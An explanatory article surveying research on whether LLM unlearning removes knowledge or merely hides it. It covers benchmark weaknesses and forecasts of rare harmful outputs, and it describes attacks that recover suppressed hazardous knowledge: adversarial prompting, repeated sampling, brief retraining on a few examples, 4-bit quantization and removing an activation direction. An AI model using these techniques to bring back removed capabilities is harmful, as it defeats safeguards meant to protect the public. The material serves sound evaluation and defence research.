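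A high Forget Quality score is easier to get with fewer questions. The score is based on the largest gap between the two models in the share of questions whose ratio falls below a given value. With 40 questions, which cover two forgotten authors, that gap must reach 32.5 percentage points before the score drops below 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough. A score of 0.919 on 40 questions corresponds to a gap of 12.5 points, so it's weak evidence that the models are alike.

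None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a score of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. They also warned that an algorithm might change a model's answers only for questions close to the ones it trained on, which would create "a false promise of unlearning". *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) points out that real cases lack a reference model, so nobody can calculate the score outside a benchmark.

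### Asking in other ways

Newer methods score much higher on TOFU. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, 2026) compared six of them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Two of the six add to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. These two did badly on Forget Quality, falling almost to zero with 20 authors to forget, so Gupta and colleagues didn't attack them further.

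They attacked the other four on the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
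| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

In *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post, Gupta and colleagues describe this as a gap between seeming to forget and resisting recovery. The gap is real, but the percentages probably overestimate retained knowledge.

Gupta and colleagues used a never-exposed model to calculate Forget Quality but reported no attack on it, so there is no recovery rate for such a model to compare against. It would get some answers right by guessing. In their main example, an unlearned model gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City, which could be guessed from the author's surname, Al-Kuwaiti. Another question asks for the same author's gender. In Maini and colleagues' tests, a Llama model that had never seen TOFU reproduced on average 36%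 of the wording of the right answers, compared with 98% after fine-tuning. That was an older model and a different measure, but the scores in the newer study closely followed the amount of shared wording, so a threshold of 0.2 looks lenient.

The scoring was also sometimes wrong. A person checked ten replies and agreed with the scoring on seven. One reply from an unlearned model gave an author's father as an architect and his mother as a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the reply scored 0.739. Another reply was correct but scored 0.190, just too low to count.

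Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't explain most of the recoveries. If it did, the easy questions should leak under every unlearning method. But scores for the same question and style correlated only weakly between methods, at no more than 0.29. A noisy scorer would also weaken the correlations, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Individual replies are better evidence than the rates, because a single reply can disprove the claim that the knowledge is unreachable. After AltPO, a model named the French literary prize that one invented author had supposedly won. After NPO, a model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his writing through their skills in art and sociology. Nobody could guess that sentence, so the knowledge was still in the weights and a prompt could reach it, even though NPO had scored 0.919.

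The style of question mattered less than one might expect. Even the style closest to a plain question recovered between 77.5% and 82.5% of the answers. This suggests that much of the gap between the two tests comes from what they measure, since Forget Quality compares probabilities and doesn't measure what the model writes.

Yoon and colleagues list translation among the changes that often bring knowledge back. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 replies, or 2.95%, but this low figure may partly reflect how they measured leaks. They counted a leak when a reply shared enough words with the reference answer. If a model replied in Arabic and the reference was in English, even a correct reply would share almost none. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero, and German scored highest at 10%.

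### Recognizing an answer the model won't give

A model can fail to produce an answer and still recognize it. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to refuse certain geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions.

Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada. They asked the trained copies whether each suggestion was correct and picked the one with the highest probability of "yes" relative to "no". When the suggestions included the right answer, this method picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model without refusal training. The refusal training had therefore left most of the knowledge in place, as one would expect of a method designed to change replies.

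The small model could already supply most of these facts, though. Over all 159 facts, including those where the right answer wasn't among the suggestions, the method was right 83.7% of the time. Taking the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker would have gained nothing by questioning the larger model. For facts that small models can't supply, the attacker would need another source of candidate answers, perhaps their own guesses, and could then use the larger model to help choose among them.

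The same test gave a clearer result for RMU, which targets the knowledge itself. Proud and Fram tested 24 configurations on two models. After edits to the deepest layer they tried, the models ranked the right ending of a sentence first in only 47% to 60% of cases. When Proud and Fram ranked candidates by the probability of "yes", the right answer came first for every fact they tested. A developer using only the sentence test would have concluded that about half the knowledge was gone. The models still recognized the facts even though all 24 configurations damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

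Gupta and colleagues found their multiple-choice style the least effective of the eight, with recovery rates from 45% to 70%. This does not necessarily contradict the previous point, because the prompt in their printed example lists no options, so the model had nothing to recognize.

Skills need their own tests. Proud and Fram tried to remove a model's ability to write Perl, a programming language, and judged the result by running the programs it wrote. They also tracked how probable the model found correct Perl code, which takes less work to measure. When that probability had fallen by the same amount, models unlearned with NPO had lost only 8% to 15% of their original success rate, while models treated with another method, RepNoise, had lost 76% to 93%. The probability was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could still do the task. A failing program doesn't prove removal either,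 because the model may retain most of what it needs and make one mistake that stops the program from running.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record one answer per question, which they build by taking the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually sample their tokens instead, so a user who repeats a question can get different answers. If each attempt has probability $p$ of revealing the forgotten fact, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

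$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an unlearned model gives the removed answer with probability $p = 1\%$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the answer appears at least once is 47% in 64 attempts and 72% in 128. A benchmark that checks only the model's most probable answer would probably record no leak, because an answer with a probability of 1% is rarely the most probable one.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a measure on this idea. They score several answers to each question and estimate the average score of the most revealing answer among $k$. On TOFU, WMDP and a set of news articles, the score rose with $k$ for almost every unlearning method they tried. They suggest that much of the suppression falls on the first revealing token. If the model picks that token anyway, it often completes the rest of the fact with high confidence.

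*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar gap. Judged by the single most probable answers, unlearning seemed to have worked, but the upper limit on expected leakage was still above 10% for 38% of the questions. The test couldn't rule out leakage that high on those questions, though the actual leakage may have been lower.

Scoring a model by the most revealing of many answers also gives it more chances to guess correctly. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the question is what number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route, and the answer is 669. The model retrained without the article got this wrong in its most probable answer, but the most revealing of 64 samples contained 669. This was not a leak, because the model had never seen the article. As in the Microsoft study, the useful figure is how much more often the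 unlearned model succeeds than the never-exposed one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy that repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. CHISEL's developers similarly added crash-causing inputs to a program's test script. On TOFU, the method brought leakage close to zero even with 128 samples per question. It covers more of the ways a model can reveal the knowledge than ordinary unlearning does, but only in answers to questions the developer already has.

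### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer sends an unlearned model 10,000 prompts and none of them brings out the unwanted knowledge. If the developer chose the prompts independently and at random from those that users will send, the result puts a limit on the leak rate. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ prompts is $(1 - p)^n$. The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

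$$(1 - p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$. A rate of 0.0003 would mean about 300 leaks in a million similar prompts. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million prompts without a leak.

| Prompts without a leak | 95% limit on the rate | Leaks still possible per million |
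|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row is the size of the smallest TOFU forget set, and the second is the number of samples that Reisizadeh and colleagues took for each question.

The calculation assumes that the developer notices every leak. If the model that grades the replies catches only half of them, the limit after 10,000 clean prompts doubles to 0.0006. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Ten thousand questions in English are weak evidence about leaks in a service whose users also write in Korean.

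The largest gap is that the limit applies only to random prompts, and a person looking for a leak doesn't choose prompts at random. The LLVM bug that Tu and colleagues found appeared only when a program read the number 153. A tester who tried 10,000 random 32-bit numbers would have about a one in 430,000 chance of hitting 153. The tester would almost certainly find no bug, and the 95% limit of 0.0003 would be correct because the true rate is far lower, but anyone who knew the number could still trigger the bug every time.

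Gupta and colleagues' approach, in which one model revises its prompts based on another's replies, is closer to what an attacker does, but it has no counterpart to the $3/n$ rule. If the attacks fail, the developer knows that this attacking model failed within its allotted tries, but can't calculate how a better one would do.

### Forecasting leaks that haven't happened

Developers can learn more from the same number of prompts if they measure how likely each one is to cause a leak. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

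They found that it often follows a regular pattern. Suppose that the most dangerous prompt in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-6}$ of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The forecast is that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest probability |
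|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

In this example, a test with a thousand prompts would very probably produce no harmful answer, but the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that draws a harmful answer about once in 15 tries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare maxima.

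Researchers tested the forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models with automatically written requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

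A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast can reveal a danger that a count of zero leaks would miss. To use it, a developer needs access to the model's probabilities or must sample each prompt many times. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, so a new kind of attack could make the forecast wrong. Jones and colleagues didn't apply the method to unlearned models.

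### When a low rate is enough

The developer of a hosted model may not need to know whether a capability is absent. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who sends prompts through a programming interface and sees only the replies and the token scores. If the attacker can't extract the knowledge this way, they can't use whatever remains in the weights. A prompt test of the complete service, with its filters on, measures what this attacker can get.

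The developer can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker's best prompts succeed once in a thousand tries, and the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. The chance of success is then about 2% per account. This protection disappears if the attacker can open a thousand accounts, so it depends on how well the developer checks users' identities.

Getting one right answer among many wrong ones may not help an attacker much. Someone who asks for a Perl program 64 times can run all 64 and keep the one that works, but with 64 replies about how to do a step in virology, there may be no safe or affordable way to tell which is correct. Measures based on the most revealing reply count both cases as leaks, which overstates the danger in the second. However, an expert who could spot the right reply would get more from the model than a beginner would, and experts are also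 the most able to act on it.

Li and colleagues propose giving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved ones, such as security professionals and virologists. Unlearning is then one safeguard among several, and a modest fall in the leak rate could be worthwhile if the loss of harmless knowledge doesn't outweigh it.

This defence of prompt tests holds only if the recovery rate stays low when people try to raise it, and if users can do nothing but send prompts. The four methods in the Microsoft study don't meet the first condition on TOFU, even if guessing accounts for a good part of their recovery rates. The second condition isn't met when users have the weights, because they can retrain the model, as Proud and Fram did when they used eight examples to restore much of a model's lost ability to write Perl.

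## What changing the weights reveals

A developer can also run a *relearning test* before releasing an unlearned model, by retraining it briefly and measuring how fast the capability returns. If the capability returns much faster than a never-exposed model acquires it, the unlearning had only suppressed it.

Most of what produced an unlearned model's old answers may still be in its weights, and a small adjustment may then be enough to bring it back into use. Rebuilding a program, by contrast, doesn't bring back a deleted function. Knight Capital's Power Peg code returned only because it was still on the servers.

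### Two models that behave alike

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model behave like one that never saw certain data is enough to remove what it learned from that data. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's token probabilities in both languages until the difference was close to zero. Real unlearning methods usually can't get this close, because the developer has no never-exposed model to copy.

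When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the never-exposed model it had been trained to copy. They also trained a model with random weights to copy the never-exposed model, then taught it Korean. It learned about as slowly as the never-exposed model. The two copies gave almost the same outputs before learning Korean, so the difference in speed must have come from something the formerly bilingual model's weights still held from before. An arithmetic experiment, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division, had the same outcome.

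Relearning speed means little without such a comparison, because training on Korean also teaches Korean to a model that never knew it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a model reproduced a suppressed secret after a single step of training on that secret, and concludes that the secret "was not removed". That may be right, but the model could also have learned the secret anew from the training text. During fifty steps of training on text from the same field that omitted the secret, the probability the edited model gave the secret stayed below 0.3%.

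### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to manage without a never-exposed model, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their test has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. Split them at random into a large set $T$ and a small set $V$.
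3. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. Train the unlearned model on $T$ alone.
5. Ask it about $V$.

Relearning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 does not help the model date the Suez Crisis. Any correct answers about $V$ beyond those expected from guessing must therefore come from information that was in the weights all along. Training on $T$ can only undo a general tendency to withhold or garble answers of this kind. Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes this as making the model "try" to answer.

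The standard behind the test is stricter than anything a prompt could check. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. High accuracy on $V$ shows that the method has failed this standard. Low accuracy doesn't show that it has passed, because a different attack might still get the answers out.

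Deeb and Roger checked whether training a model on $T$ would reveal the answers to the questions in $V$. They used invented names and birthdays, which the model had never seen before, and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They then applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They report a recovery rate:

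$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 83%, so most of the knowledge would still be in the weights. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 25% on material it should have retained, training on $T$ brought most of the years back.

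The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not much above chance. This was only one dataset, but the result supports Liu's view that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to unlearn, and it suggests that benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning methods look more durable than they are.

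A test like this should also recover knowledge that is known to be there. To check, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on them from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ quickly raised it to 83%.

The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an unlearned model that answered none of 20 questions on one topic. Training it on some of the answers brought back little beyond those answers, which could mean either that the facts were gone or that the method had hidden them one by one. Another model in the same paper returned to 58% accuracy on the forget set after further training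 on harmless data.

### Eight examples of Perl

Skills don't divide into independent facts. A model that relearns loops from one program can use them in every other program, so there is no clean way to choose $T$ and $V$. Proud and Fram instead removed a skill and measured how much of it a little training restored.

Researchers used RMU to make Qwen3-8B worse at Perl. They called a run a clean stop if the model lost at least half of its original success rate in Perl while its success rates in the neighbouring languages Python and Bash each fell by less than ten percentage points. When they edited just one of the model's 36 layers, all five runs were clean stops. They then trained each of the five resulting models on eight examples, and each regained at least half of the Perl success rate it had lost.

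Eight programs can't contain much of a programming language, so most of what returned was probably in the weights already. But Proud and Fram had no comparison model that had never seen Perl, and a model that knows Python and Bash might pick up some Perl from eight examples. The edited models could also still write some working Perl, so the result shows how easily a mild edit can be reversed.

Broader edits removed more of the model's ability in Perl, but they were hard to stop before they damaged Bash too much. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In five further runs with a stopping rule fixed in advance, three damaged Bash too much before they reached the target for Perl. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material the model was meant to keep, but all five new runs damaged Bash too much before they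 reached the Perl target.

They conclude that unlearning after training is not yet enough on its own to support the safety case for an open-weight model. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and used Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. Still, a method that can't separate Perl from Bash seems unlikely to separate dangerous virology from the rest of biology.

### Why so little training is enough

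Training on $T$ can help with $V$ only if the unlearning method blocked both sets of facts in much the same way. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests that relearning a few items reopens a pathway that all the forgotten items share. Before any retraining, it scored how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was inside each unlearned model. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and to recover somewhat more (0.35).

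Sentence form seems to be part of what the facts share. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to restore their full names with two sets of training questions. The first set was about the same authors but never asked for their names. For example, it asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set asked for full names, but only those of other authors, such as one born in Taipei. The second set was consistently better at restoring the forgotten names, although it contained none of them. After one gradient ascent run, it restored names within a few updates, while the first set restored none.

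In an earlier benchmark, relearning worked best with text on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the on-topic datasets were larger, so the models trained on them for longer. With equal training, most of the advantage disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about the books. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover, presumably because the model could no longer meet the unlearning objective by suppressing one type of sentence.

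Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for an explanation in the model's activations. When a model reads the forget set, most of the variation in its activations lies along a few dominant directions, each a weighted mix of the numbers in a layer. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions.

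In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along direction $k$ after $T_r$ steps is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If training has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. An unlearning method that works on the minor directions should therefore last longer.

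Xiao and colleagues built such a method and put it through Deeb and Roger's test, using WMDP's computer-security questions. The original model scored 57.6%. The basic method in these rows disrupts the outputs of certain blocks inside each layer:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With a loss that targets minor directions | 26.0% | 52.0% |
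| With dominant directions removed from each update | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last score is close to chance, and the model kept almost all of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from removing dominant directions from each update, which other researchers had proposed earlier. The formula also implies that an attacker could reverse the remaining changes by training for much longer, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal along minor directions would largely cancel out.

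Unlearning runs may also be too short to erase much. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then continued with English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. If they brought French back into the training data then, the model recovered it immediately, but if they waited longer, it relearned French much less readily.

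In models trained on an artificial grammar, a consistent push in the training data drives the suppression, while random noise in the updates causes the slower loss of the underlying capability. With step size $\eta$, updates that all point the same way move a weight by about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. Random updates partly cancel and move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If a developer makes the steps ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps, but erasing the underlying capability takes a hundred times as many.

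Developers usually take small steps in unlearning to protect the model's other abilities, so they are likely to stop after the material is suppressed but long before it is lost. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights back towards their original values, another way to protect those abilities, could preserve the suppressed material indefinitely. They studied training on a narrower range of text, not an unlearning method, so the same timing may not hold for RMU or NPO. Training for much longer isn't an obvious remedy, since the noise would presumably also wear away any other ability that the training data didn't exercise.

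### Changes that vanish when the model is saved

A developer can unintentionally release a different model from the one they tested. Training software commonly stores each weight in 32 bits, while the released file often uses a 16-bit format called bf16. Saving in bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest number the format can represent. Near 0.0123, these numbers are about 0.000061 apart. If a weight started at one of them and unlearning moved it by less than half that gap, or about 0.00003, saving restores its original value. In general, rounding erases changes smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight.

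Gentle unlearning consists largely of such changes. In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs with two methods, the log-probability of correct Perl code fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the models still in training as in the saved copies. The saved copies also ran with less precise arithmetic, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference.

Relearned abilities can disappear in the same way. When Proud and Fram evaluated a model in 16 bits after the gentlest retraining on eight examples, it lost about 82% of the Perl performance it had regained. The gains from stronger retraining survived almost completely, so the format doesn't protect against relearning. But a tester who retrained a model gently and then saved it in 16 bits could wrongly conclude that its Perl ability was gone.

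In another experiment, rounding a model's weights erased 37% to 41% of the changes that had removed its refusals, but the model still complied with harmful requests about as often as before. Counting the surviving changes therefore doesn't show how the model will behave, so the developer has to test the file that people will run.

People who run open-weight models on modest hardware often round them much more coarsely, which is called quantization. With $N$ bits per weight, a common method uses steps of size

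$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 with 4 bits, and the change is lost. With 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so it survives.

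The effect on real models was large. Unlearning methods that protected the model's other abilities left it with an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget, and rounding to 4 bits raised this to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These are some of the scores for questions about a set of BBC news articles, where a higher number means that the replies overlap more with the correct answers:

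| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| After gradient ascent | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| After NPO | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Never exposed to the articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |

Both unlearned models look much like the never-exposed one at full precision, but much like the original when their weights are rounded to 4 bits. This is in one respect better evidence than a relearning test, because rounding supplies no training data, and the never-exposed model gained hardly anything from it. The unlearned models' extra knowledge of the articles must therefore already have been in their weights.

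Larger changes can survive the rounding. Zhang and colleagues made them only in the parts of the model that mattered most for the forget set. This kept much more of the material hidden at 4 bits, but it could seriously damage the model's other abilities. One model's score on general factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

### Absence as a cost

An obvious objection to relearning tests is that enough training will teach virology to any model. Proud and Fram accept the premise. An attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible.

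The definition of absence allows for this because it compares the model with a never-exposed one, and a ratio of costs can express the comparison. Let $C_u$ be the cost of bringing the unlearned model up to a certain level of skill, and $C_0$ the cost of bringing a never-exposed model to the same level. The useful number is

$$r = \frac{C_u}{C_0}$$

Suppose a never-exposed model needs 10,000 examples to reach 60% on a virology test. If the unlearned model needs only 50, then $r$ is 0.005 and the unlearning hid the skill without removing much of it. If it needs about 10,000, then $r$ is close to 1 and the attacker gains nothing from the model's earlier exposure. For a deleted function, $r$ is 1 as long as the developer left no trace of how it worked.

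Because the ratio depends on the attack, Lee and colleagues tried several versions of their retraining and reported the one that recovered the most. Resistance to one kind of attack may be little evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing after an attacker deletes the activation direction associated with refusal. The models still refused at least 88.8% of the time under that attack, but ordinary fine-tuning broke the refusals within eight steps.

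The ratio can also be greater than 1. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning attack. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten digit than the retrained model did when the images were handwritten digits, but more of the forgotten attribute when they were photographs of celebrities. A ratio above 1 may only mean that unlearning has left the model bad at learning anything. To check for this, Proud and Fram taught one group of edited models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five and the unedited model learned six, so the editing hadn't destroyed their ability to learn.

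A failed attack is also weak evidence of removal unless the same attack works on a model whose knowledge is merely hidden. In another experiment, Proud and Fram didn't attack their edited models because their attacks had restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed.

For preventing misuse, the absolute effort needed to train a capability into a model also matters. If a never-exposed model can learn a dangerous task from a hundred public examples, so can a model from which the task is truly absent, so removing it offers only brief protection. Conversely, suppression can be useful if reversing it takes enough effort. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, describe LOCUS, a method that finds the components most responsible for a capability and edits them in directions that other tasks use least. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% while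 keeping 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 39.8% but kept only 87.4%.

When Das and Roy retrained the models on the dangerous subjects, the one edited with LOCUS generally recovered more slowly than the others, but its score still rose substantially. They describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". How much protection the delay gives depends on how many more examples and how much more computing an attacker would need, and whether the attacker could get them.

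## What inspecting the model's internals shows

A relearning test measures how easily a capability comes back, but only under the kinds of training that somebody tried. Looking inside the model might tell us more. The developer of the photo program could check whether `share()` was gone by listing the functions in the finished file. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, aims to do something similar for neural networks.

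A language model's file contains billions of weights but no labels explaining what they do, so researchers have to work that out by experiment. They disagree about which parts to examine. Some study individual neurons, while others study directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's activations, because a direction can represent a concept even when no single neuron does.

### What a neuron adds

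Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, which read the list of numbers for the current token and add something back to it. If $h$ is the list, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its output vector, the block changes the list to

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i w_i$$

A neuron's activation depends on the text, but its output vector is a fixed list of weights. A researcher can therefore study both which texts activate the neuron and which words its output makes more likely.

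According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, neurons look much less confusing when judged by what they add to the model's computation than by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

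A neuron like this is easy to interpret, but deleting it to remove the model's knowledge of hacking tools would probably also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. Similarly, the compiler kept `compress()` in the photo program because the code for saving pictures still used it.

### Right answers that still rank first

Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines publicly available models trained with unlearning methods to forget a collection of texts on computer security. They tested the models on WMDP's computer security questions and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge without removing it. The figures below come from a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

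In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

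To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to match what it knows to the listed options, and it can fail at this step even when it knows the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. Its weights were unchanged, so it hadn't lost any knowledge. Internal features associated with harm and refusal were reducing the attention it paid to the correct option, and counteracting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

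The count of 14 models would be more convincing with a comparison to a model never exposed to the material. The questions a model got right before unlearning are likely to include the easier ones, so even a never-exposed model might rank the right answer first on well over a quarter of them. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, because unlearning can disturb a model's probabilities enough to make this test unreliable too.

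Experiments that change the model's internals give stronger evidence. In several models, each with about 460,000 neurons, Shone and Dunlap returned just a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. The reset restores part of the original model, so in principle it could have put the answers back. Another of their experiments avoids this problem and also shows how some of the methods hide an answer.

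### A disturbance and a block

In some of the models, text about computer security shifts the activations a long way in one direction, and the later layers can't use the result. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, as Dang, Hoang and colleagues had done for unlearning methods like RMU. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test worked this way.

A small example shows how a shift can hide an answer without erasing it. Suppose the activations are $(2, -1, 0)$, and the first two numbers tell the later layers which answer to give. Unlearning adds 50 to the third number. Transformers rescale each list to a standard size before a layer uses it, so if that size is 1, the later layers receive roughly

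$$(0.04,\; -0.02,\; 1.00) \quad\text{instead of}\quad (0.89,\; -0.45,\; 0)$$

The answer is still there, but the signal is about 22 times weaker. To recover it, a researcher can remove whatever lies along the direction of the shift. If $v$ is a list of length 1 pointing in that direction, the corrected activations are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For two of the unlearning methods, this step alone raised the share of questions where the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. An earlier post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that the same operation recovered much of the hazardous knowledge in a model treated with RMU.

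This experiment only removes the direction $v$ from the activations. Because $v$ is the same for every question, removing it can't supply the answers to hundreds of different ones. The additional correct answers must have come from what was left in the unlearned model.

The other mechanism blocks the answer near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to withstand retraining) all produced it. In these models, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then is suppressed shortly before the end. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or up to several hundred times as active with TAR.

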